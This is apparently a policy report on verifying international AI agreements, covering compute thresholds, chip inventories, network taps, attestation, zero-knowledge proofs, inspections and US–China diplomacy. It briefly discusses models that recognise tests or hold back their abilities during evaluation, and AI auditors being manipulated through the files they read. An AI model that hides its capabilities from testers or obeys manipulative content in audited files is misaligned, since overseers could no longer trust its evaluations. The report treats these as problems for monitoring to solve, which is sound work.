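| Test results | The right model, with and without its safeguards, and its written reasoning | Unreleased capabilities and ways around the safeguards |
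| Security practice | Staff interviews, access rules, network plans and incident reports | Weak points that a spy or saboteur could use |

Inspectors could check chips soonest. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors could count chips and install cameras with existing technology if states let them in. Inspectors would follow chips through their narrow supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres.

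A chip inventory is also the least sensitive item on the list, according to Baker and colleagues, because a competitor gains little directly from knowing who owns which chips. They accept that an enemy could use the locations to choose targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent is less reassuring for a state that has no nuclear weapons to deter an attack, as Iran's complaints about the IAEA suggest.

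Inspectors would need training records to learn what a state had trained, because a chip inventory shows only how much it could train. One approach is to add up every use of the chips and check whether the chip time left unaccounted for would be enough for a forbidden training run.

A hypothetical data centre runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, or 108 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 69 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm that 60 million chip-hours went to permitted work, only 48 million remain, so the site cannot have carried out the forbidden run in that time. But two such sites would have 96 million unexplained chip-hours between them. If they could train one model together, inspectors could not clear either site by inspecting that site alone.

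To close that gap, inspectors would have to account for more of the work, and they would learn more in the process. According to Daley, they might learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which facilities support national security, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable industrial process.

Inspectors might want a model's weights for two reasons. They could look for internal signs that the model recognises tests, and they could confirm that the developer actually uses the model they tested, rather than having submitted a weaker one. But a thief who copies the weights has the product itself and needs only computers to run it, whereas an inspector who glimpses a centrifuge learns something that might help an engineer build one after a lot more work.

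METR's work with OpenAI gives an idea of the access inspectors would need to check test results. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on non-public information. It therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty could hardly give an inspected company or government the right to block conclusions, because the other side would never know whether an alarming result had been withheld.

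Tests can expose the inspectors' secrets too. A test of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction may contain questions that a government wants to keep classified, and a developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass.

Inspectors could learn about some of the risk that a capability limit leaves out by examining a developer's security practices. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes stricter isolation, encryption of the copies saved during training, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment test that the model must pass before employees can use it. Inspectors could check whether staff follow these rules. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes interviews, audits of documents and possibly code reviews. More thorough inspections would produce notes that are more useful to someone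 planning a break-in.

A treaty could not rely on the least sensitive check alone. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the developer use its chips as it declared?
- Do the declared models and activities follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do any large-scale work that nobody declared?
- Are there large data centres or collections of chips that nobody declared?

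A cheat will choose whichever kind of violation inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching each of three kinds and a 20 percent chance of catching the fourth, a careful cheat has about a 20 percent chance of being caught. Extra access at well-monitored sites would then expose more secrets without making cheating much riskier.

### How AI compares with uranium

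*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the IAEA a "vital role model" for monitoring AI compute. The comparison works best for counting. Before the attacks of 2025, inspectors could report Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. Chips can also be counted, because each is a physical object in one place at a time.

Dangerous capabilities have no such unit. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* adds that an inspector can measure a centrifuge plant's output without matching the plant's abilities. But people testing a model need enough skill to recognise a dangerous answer and to notice when the model is holding back. If the model is better at chemistry than they are, they may miss both.

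Large data centres are reasonably easy to find, perhaps easier than a small enrichment plant. Wasil and colleagues note that the centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared satellites can detect. They also describe how a state might hide one by building it underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or placing it inside a power plant.

Even after inspectors find the building, satellite images cannot show whether its hot chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Training also leaves nothing like the uranium dust that lets IAEA inspectors investigate a room years later. Once a run ends and someone erases the records, inspectors may be unable to tell from the chips what they were used for. They would need reliable records made during the run.

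Inspectors would also have to act before the violator could benefit. A state that diverts uranium still has to turn it into a weapon, and the IAEA tries to detect the loss before then. A large training run also takes months, which gives inspectors a comparable opportunity, but only until training ends, because the developer can then use the model almost at once. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

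Inspectors cannot reliably eliminate a model once it has been copied. They were able to verify the destruction of Syria's declared chemical plants, but deleting one copy of a model's weights leaves the others intact, and no inspector could prove that the last copy was gone. Controlling chips is a partial remedy, since anyone with a stolen copy needs hardware to run it, and a lot of hardware to run it for millions of users. But Baker and colleagues caution that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale.

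### The case for counting computation

A compute threshold also becomes less accurate over time. In the data centre example, if better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given capability, a developer could build the model that governments were worried about with 35 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. The run would fit within the 48 million unexplained chip-hours at a single site, and it would be legal because it would use only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the limit.

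A threshold on training computation would also miss improvements made when a model is in use. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason for longer, and Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. A developer could stop training just under the threshold and use the saved computation later to run the model for longer. To detect that, inspectors would have to monitor how people use the model, which would bring them close to customers' private data and to intelligence or military work.

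Despite these gaps, compute has practical advantages over the other substitutes. A large training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and months of coordinated work, so it produces evidence before the model is finished. Inspectors who measure compute also do not have to judge whether a model cheated on a test or detected that it was being tested. According to MIRI, AI capabilities in 2026 are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so a treaty that relied entirely on tests would depend on methods that are still being developed.

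Inspectors can account for chips with less intrusion than for electricity or algorithms, the alternatives that Baker and colleagues considered. Electricity has too many other uses, and an algorithm takes up so little space that inspectors would have to search almost everywhere for it.

Compute is therefore most convincing as a trigger for closer scrutiny, as in Belfield's scheme. A government that wanted to know whether a model was dangerous would still need the tests, despite all their problems. A run below the threshold would attract less attention, but it would not count as safe.

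Baker and colleagues do not expect any fixed threshold to work indefinitely, because chips also keep getting faster and more plentiful. They see inspections as a way to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict the production of chips or even large experiments with new algorithms, but both would be costly.

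The threshold would also need regular revision, and the right direction is not obvious. Keeping it fixed, or lowering it as algorithms improve, would open more companies and smaller data centres, and their secrets, to inspection. Raising it to follow only the few largest developers, as Belfield proposes, would leave systems uninspected even if they had capabilities previously considered dangerous. States could accept the same inspectors and chip counts and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

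## Ways to check AI compliance while revealing less

An inspector checking whether a data centre carried out a forbidden training run does not need the developer's algorithms or its customers' data. The ideal check would reveal only whether the state kept the rule. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

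Managed access limits what inspectors learn in nuclear and chemical plants, where a host can cover sensitive equipment with a sheet. Computer records are harder to cover because the entries that prove what a chip did are often secret themselves. Most AI proposals therefore let a machine read the records and give inspectors only the result of the check. Arms control researchers have spent about three decades trying to build a similar machine for inspecting nuclear warheads.

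### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

If two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, inspectors have to confirm that the object in a sealed container is a warhead and not a dummy. They could check by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would also reveal the weapon's design.

An information barrier is a layer of electronics or software between the detector and the inspector. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes how the detector might measure the amount of plutonium in the object and its mix of isotopes. The barrier hides these readings and shows the inspector only a pass or fail for each.

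Britain and Norway tested this in a joint project that began in 2007. In their 2009 exercise, Norway played a nuclear-armed state and Britain sent the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead, so nobody could learn real secrets. The two countries had designed the information barrier together, and its only output was whether it had recognised the source.

The barrier worked, and the hosts let foreign inspectors follow the object through a mock dismantlement while controlling what they saw. The inspectors were less sure about the object's origin, because seals and cameras could show that the object they had tagged reached the dismantling room, but not that it had ever been a warhead. The exercise tested procedures more than secrecy, because the cobalt used in it could not reveal a weapon design.

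Both states would have to trust the electronics used to inspect a real warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden features could leak secrets to the inspectors or let fake warheads pass. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a MIRI working paper, concludes that researchers have failed to build an electronic system that both sides trust for this purpose, apart from extremely simple chips. That is discouraging for AI, since a leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

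Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. *ZKPs* (2020) explains a Princeton method that can use film. The host secretly exposes two films so that each holds a reverse image of the warhead, and seals them in boxes. The inspectors put one box behind a warhead they already accept as genuine and the other behind the one they want to check, then irradiate both. If the objects match, each new image cancels the reverse image, and both films turn flat grey.

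A host with a fake could prepare one film to suit it, but the inspectors choose which film goes behind which object, so the trick would work only half the time. The host would have about one chance in a thousand of passing ten independent tests. The method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) also points out that the equipment never measures the sensitive information, so nobody has to protect it afterwards.

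The inspectors still need one warhead they know to be genuine, which is the problem they had in Norway. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) says these methods also often need specialised hardware and give only limited, one-time measurements. Other techniques record a full spectrum of the object, but *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says a spectrum holds so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive.

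Checking AI compliance would be harder than inspecting a warhead. Warhead inspectors have one question about a static object, while a large data centre handles millions of jobs a day and the inspectors' questions may change as models improve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with the radiation detector used under the INF Treaty and finds no AI measurement that experts on all sides would accept in the same way.

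### Six layers of checks

In July 2025 Baker and colleagues sorted the main proposals for AI into six layers. Three rely on devices and three on people.

| Layer | What the inspecting side gets | What it has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Protected records of what the chips ran | The chips' design and their manufacturers | Some versions are common, but not secure enough against a hostile state |
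| Network taps | Evidence of the data passing between chips, for confidential analysis | Taps that both sides have vetted, and the computers that analyse the data | Parts exist, but nobody has proven a full system |
| Analog sensors | Readings such as power use, and the results of re-running samples | The sensors and the computers that do the re-running | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | The staff who come forward | Ready to set up |
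| Interviews | Answers from staff | Its own ability to notice lies | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Whatever its own agencies find | Its own agencies | In use for other purposes |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would compensate for each other's failures. If each of the six layers independently had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time.

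The paper calls the layers "largely independent", which probably overstates the independence of those in the middle of the table. Network taps and analog sensors both need secure computers to analyse what they collect, so one flaw in those computers could weaken both layers. All three layers that rely on people become weaker if a state limits its secret project to a few loyal staff.

The paper is a working draft based on published research and 18 expert interviews. According to the paper, cheats will probably be able to get around the device-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

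### Chips that report on themselves

Attestation would give inspectors the most direct view of what a chip did. The chip checks its own software when it starts up. It then runs the work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner, and signs a short record of the work with a secret key stored in the hardware.

The record can use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, to identify a model without revealing it. Anyone who later sees the file can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A developer's code, data and model go into the chip, which produces a signed statement that it ran an approved program on the model with a particular hash.

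Similar features could show roughly where a chip is. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that answer signals from servers around the world, so that the response times reveal each chip's general location. A rival would learn less from this than from a visit, but the method works only if the chip's secret key is kept safe.

Nvidia's H100 already has a trusted execution environment, which companies use to protect data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology still needs research before governments could rely on it to check AI workloads. It cites an earlier assessment by Heim and colleagues, who called detailed checks of this kind "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although they thought the technology was getting closer to allowing them.

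Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. China would have to believe that an American-designed chip reports accurately, and any state that owned one would have to believe it doesn't reveal too much. Cankaya recommends that researchers put little effort into AI chips that two rival states could both trust. He would rather each side used its own equipment and compared the results.

### From a chatbot's answer to a verdict

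Cankaya's design combines network taps, re-running and a secure facility. Suppose China is checking an American data centre:

1. A customer's question enters a group of AI chips through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter copies the light to a network tap.
2. The tap calculates hashes of all the traffic without interpreting it, and sends out only the hashes.
3. American equipment calculates the same hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else. It passes them on to China with the original timing removed, because tiny delays could carry a hidden message.
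4. The American operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each part of it was.
5. Later, China picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching records into sealed computers inside the data centre.
6. China, the United States and a third party each have their own computers there. Each set checks that the records match the hashes, runs the computation again and tests whether it followed the rules.
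7. If the computers agree, both governments get the verdict. When nothing is wrong, it can be as short as a list of the hashes they checked.

The operator fails the check if it cannot produce a record that matches its hash. The records never leave the building, even in encrypted form.

Each government relies on its own computers, so neither has to trust a chip made by the other. Both need to inspect only simple parts such as the splitter, which can be made by fusing glass fibres together. This avoids the worst problem of the information barrier, which required both governments to trust the same electronics.

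Some of the technology is already in commercial use. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its trading network. But such systems were not designed to withstand the intelligence service of a hostile state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap in which the two sides' processors check each other's work, so that neither side has to trust the other's, but this design is also schematic. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft. He still does not know how to install the taps securely, how to power them, or how to raise an alarm when the two sides' devices produce different results.

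He wants the equipment to cost less than 10 percent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Training would be harder to tap than a chatbot service because the chips exchange far more data with each other.

A failed check could result from an attempt to cheat, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. If inspectors checked a million samples a year and one in 100,000 failed by accident, they would have to explain ten false alarms. Governments would have to agree beforehand how to investigate failures, and each investigation could require the host to reveal more.

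### How much re-running is enough

The same method could check a declared training run. A developer normally saves copies of a model as it trains. Inspectors could pick two successive copies, resume training from the earlier one with the declared data and code, and see whether this produces the later one. The check uses the developer's records and returns a match or a mismatch.

Inspectors would only have to re-run a small share of the work. If a fraction p of the recorded pieces of work is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

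1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding a false record with 300 checks if 1 percent of the records are false, or with 3,000 checks if 0.1 percent are. The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre, so this is one of the more promising parts of the scheme.

But 1 percent of a large total can be enough for a forbidden run. In the earlier example, the data centre had 108 million chip-hours and a forbidden run needed 69 million. One percent of the centre's total would be about 1.1 million, far too little, but across 100 such sites it would be 108 million. If the sites could work together, inspectors would need to make more checks or find other evidence.

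Re-running also has to give exactly the same answer as the original. AI chips round their results slightly, and the rounding depends on the order in which the chips add numbers. Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding exactly for one small model, but this requires the operator to have recorded details such as the hardware, the software and the number of requests the chips handled together. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors still need tests to recognise code and data designed to make a false record pass.

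Even perfect re-running checks only the work the operator recorded. Power meters might show whether the operator left any work out of the record, because every operation uses electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this idea on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*.

In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) The 116 percent is an upper bound, but a schedule designed to evade the meter hid at least 41 percent. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper bound fell to about 6 percent.

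This is useful evidence because Baker co-wrote the six-layer paper, which had proposed analog sensors, and the new results show how weak one of those sensors is on its own. The 6 percent figure may be optimistic for a real inspection, because the researchers assumed a perfect meter and worked with individual chips, while a data centre has thousands of chips plus cooling equipment and other machines.

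The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing whether inspectors can clear a computer's memory by filling it with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces to confirm that the data is all there. Full memory would leave no room for an undeclared model. Cankaya describes this work as early-stage.

### Tests in a facility that both sides trust

Capability tests need secrecy in both directions, to protect the developer's model and the inspectors' questions.

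Inside a secure facility, the developer could load the model and the inspectors could load their questions. Only the score or a pass/fail result would leave the facility. The facility could use trusted execution environments that run only code both sides have approved. Inspectors would also compare the model's hash with that of the model customers use.

Scher and Thiergart expected minimal versions of this to be available soon, but thought existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a state. They called a computing facility that both rivals could trust "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues still list building one as unfinished work. Cankaya's version gives each party separate computers, which reduces the need to trust any single machine. But the host has to let computers controlled by a rival read its most sensitive data, so it could tolerate almost no leak from the room.

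Checking some rules, such as a ban on using a model for certain purposes, would require judgement as well as arithmetic. Cankaya describes a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". He warns that such auditors would have to resist manipulation through the files they read.

Even short answers can reveal a secret if inspectors can ask many questions. Twenty yes-or-no questions are enough to find one number among a million, so an inspector could learn the exact size of a model by repeatedly asking whether it was larger than some figure. The two sides would have to agree on which questions inspectors could ask and how many.

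Refusing to answer can also reveal information. In Cankaya's design, a device can pass on one bit each time it deliberately causes a fault. He suggests limiting the number of faults and investigating if either side exceeds the limit.

### Proofs instead of trusted computers

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for the secure room. The developer's computers would do the work and produce a mathematical proof that they had done it as declared. The inspectors would check the proof on their own machines without seeing the model or the data.

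*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three uses:

- A proof can show that a particular model produced a given output.
- It can show that every step of a training run used the declared data.
- It can show that the run had some property, such as producing a model that reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The cost of this kind of proof does not grow with the number of training steps.

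Proofs still take a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, on roughly 1,500 words of text. At that speed, 300 random checks would take the chip almost three days. This might be practical for an occasional audit of a small model, but frontier models are much larger.

There may also be theoretical limits. The goal of *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) is to make checks both quick and secret, but the paper cites a result showing that quick checks have limits for computations that rely on certain outside sources of information, even when secrecy isn't required.

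*Zero knowledge verification* (2026) is more optimistic. It estimates that engineers could have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, with less than 10 percent overhead during training, and that custom chips secure enough for verification would take six to ten years. These are the proposal's own estimates, and it also lists 13 open problems.

### Asking the people who did the work

Interviews and whistleblowing need no special hardware. Staff know what they worked on, and a well-designed programme can limit what they disclose. Baker and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers report privately and only on whether someone broke the agreed rules. An engineer could then report an undeclared project without describing its algorithms.

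People can also reveal information that devices would never record. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, divided into four groups. Only one group covers checking the use of declared chips. The others cover finding covert projects, monitoring high-risk organisations and preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge.

Whistleblowing is an unreliable check because nobody can predict whether insiders will come forward. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, yet many years passed before a well-placed insider defected. Engineers in a secret AI project would take similar risks by speaking out, especially in a state that punishes whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, suggests that governments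 may need a further agreement so that people who report AI violations can claim protection from persecution.

Interviews have a similar problem. Inspectors can compare what several employees say and look for contradictions, but coached employees may give consistent answers. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help one day, but that governments could abuse it.

### When inspectors replace missing technology

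If governments wanted an agreement soon, they would have to do without most of these devices. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They remained hopeful because greater access can often substitute for better technology. Chip counts are one example of this substitution and could begin almost immediately, according to MIRI's 2026 summary of their work.

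Letting inspectors on site brings back some of the intrusion the devices were meant to avoid, though how much depends on what the inspectors do there. Counting chips reveals little, but inspectors who read code and training logs to make up for a missing attestation system could learn the developer's most valuable secrets.

Scher and Thiergart's most appealing compromise limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's text answers but not the much larger flow of data required for training across many groups. Inspectors would have to examine the cables and keep monitoring the building, but would not need to see any code.

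Even the more advanced designs would still need inspectors. Cankaya's system needs continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. It protects the contents of the computers through closer monitoring of the building. That may suit a company worried about its algorithms, but it would do less for a government like Iran's, which complains that inspections could help someone bomb its facilities.

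### Better analysis can make harmless data sensitive

Daley raised a broader objection in August 2026, that even if each device reveals only what it should, better AI can extract more from the results. A series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing capacity is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers, these reports and records could reveal when a new model was likely to be ready.

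A state also has to consider that it cannot take back the reports it shares, and that a rival could store them and analyse them in ten years' time with software that does not yet exist.

Daley thinks this would speed up the feedback loop in which states restrict access because they fear spying, and opponents of an agreement then use the remaining doubt to demand more access. A rival could use better analysis to recover some of the missing information, but that would make the inspected state even more cautious, so a technically better monitoring system can make agreement harder.

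The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* summarises a talk in which Vaynman had already asked how the transparency–security trade-off applies to new monitoring technology, including AI and small satellites.

The draft treaty on superintelligence promises to protect commercial and other confidential information. But it also provides for separate American and Chinese verification efforts, built on each country's intelligence services. These efforts would receive declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, which would give the information to the people best able to draw unwanted conclusions from it.

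Daley's loop is plausible but hypothetical, since there is no AI agreement in which to observe it. It also depends on what the devices release, because daily reports would reveal much more to an analyst than one verdict a year. The INF Treaty's radiation sensor is an encouraging precedent, because its narrower measurement made agreement easier. But the sensor was used to answer one question about missiles that changed slowly, and each new AI model could give inspectors a reason to ask for more information.

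He answers his own objection with a requirement he calls "filterability". The system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information. The inspected state should also be able to check what inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told, because a promise from the inspectors to ignore other information would not be enough.

The two governments would first agree on what each device could reveal. Experts would then test how much each one leaked when someone asked it many questions or combined its answers with other data. The agreement would also limit how long inspectors could keep the results. Cankaya's design provides part of this, since the host gets a copy of everything that leaves the taps and the secure room. The host can then see what its rival received, though not what the rival concluded from it.

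Daley cites recent, early-stage research on minimal disclosure, which means giving inspectors no more information than a check requires. It measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This shows that researchers can measure leakage, at least in small cases. As Daley points out, it does not show that a whole inspection system could do the same against a hostile government.

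Such a government could attack the equipment, pressure its guards, and combine the official results with stolen data. Rules about what inspectors may keep cannot limit what the government's intelligence services work out from other sources. Daley therefore says that whether AI monitoring can be filterable against a state "remains conjecture", and he expects some leakage whatever the design.

Daley proposes that governments, laboratories and chip makers start testing monitoring systems together before anyone negotiates a treaty. They would measure what each system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. An international group of scientists developed and tested monitoring methods for the nuclear test ban before governments agreed on the treaty. Their work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national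 or unofficial exercises.

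## What governments, companies and researchers say about inspecting AI

The joint exercises Daley proposes would need governments willing to let a rival check something. In public, officials have mostly argued about who should make AI rules and have said little about inspectors.

### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

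The next day Kratsios urged governments to develop their own expertise and institutions and to cooperate mainly by sharing best practices, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. Both remarks appear in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

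None of these statements mentions inspection. They reject an outside authority over AI, and an international inspectorate with powers of its own would probably count as one. But the statements leave open whether Washington would let Chinese inspectors into an American data centre in return for the same right in China. The INF Treaty gave two governments the right to inspect each other without creating an authority over them. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, agreements between two parties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time.

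Trump has also spoken in favour of using AI to verify compliance. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". The system would be used to check laboratories, and the proposal does not cover access to AI developers.

### China

China has proposed more international rules than the United States, but it has not clearly proposed inspection. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for testing based on AI risk levels, for technology that people can review, monitor and trace, and for UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency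 response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

The 2023 initiative comes fairly close to an agreed AI risk level, but it does not set a level or name anyone who would check it. It also stresses respect for national sovereignty. A government could support everything in it and still intend to test only its own companies, with its own officials.

China's view of verification is therefore unclear. It supports global governance but may still refuse to admit foreign inspectors. Similarly, the United States may accept some kinds of inspection even though it rejects global governance.

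### Other governments

Some smaller states have come closer to discussing inspection. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) is a transcript of the Security Council debate at which Kratsios spoke. Panama's foreign minister said there that private AI development could not keep escaping public scrutiny, and he wanted the Council to promote international standards that ensured independent auditing. He did not say who would appoint the auditors or whether a state could turn them away.

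Algeria's foreign minister put sovereignty first among his three concerns. He wanted states to have authority over their own data and suggested the UN's cybercrime convention as a legal basis. He also complained of unequal access, saying that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but only 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. He didn't object to inspection, but an inspection system would have to address his point about data.

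Sovereignty can also be an argument for international control. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that a few countries and companies create most AI and make most of its rules, and concluded that a global framework was necessary to limit their power over everyone else. American officials appealed to national independence to reject such a framework. For a country with no leading AI company, the framework would mostly restrain others, which helps explain the difference.

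Britain and France also want international action. At the 2026 meeting, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave the protection of the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework. Hürriyet Daily News does not report that either asked for inspectors.

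Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who chairs an international report on AI safety, made the most explicit call for verification. He told the 2025 meeting that countries may not trust each other, so their agreements would have to be verifiable. He said verification would take new technology, as it had for nuclear weapons.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) described this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

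Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and their governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

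It is unclear whether that exchange took place as planned. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on 11 November on a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had begun by establishing the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that they planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI, but by early December there was no clear public confirmation that officials who know how to test models had held a working session.

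The Shenzhen meeting produced two announcements, both from the American side. Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The plan was still a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win.

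Bessent announced the other result, saying the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he sees this as one of the trip's achievements. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. China's official account is also less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xi as telling Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

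Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They would also have to define "major operation" and decide how much a human must do, since an officer who approves a machine's list of targets in ten seconds is involved in some sense. Even to check that an officer gave that approval, an inspector would need records from inside a rival's command system, which armed forces guard more closely than almost anything in a commercial data centre.

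The dialogue, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding give no access to foreign or international inspectors. The channel would carry each government's reports about itself, with all the weaknesses of self-reporting. Through an exchange of testing practices, each side would learn how the other tests its models, but not what the tests found. The exchange could still help later if the two governments used it to agree on a scoring method, which would remove one source of dispute. METR got three incompatible results for one model by scoring the same attempts in three ways.

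The countries were becoming less open with each other about hardware. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes a consultant, George Chen, who thought the two sides might start with something easier, such as farm trade, to build trust. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

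### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

Companies have offered outsiders more access than governments have, though on their own terms. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord was voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but gives no role to a foreign or international inspector. An auditor might reassure the US government or a company's shareholders, but the Chinese government would have no say in choosing the auditor and no right to read the working papers.

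Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had gone further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

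An embedded evaluator could see much more than a visiting auditor, including unreleased models and tests that went badly. That would partly address METR's concern that a test before release reveals little without deep access to the developer's systems. But the proposal alone would not give access to anyone acting for a foreign government. A company can choose an evaluator it trusts, ask for confidentiality and end the arrangement, but the host of a treaty inspector could not expect to do any of these things.

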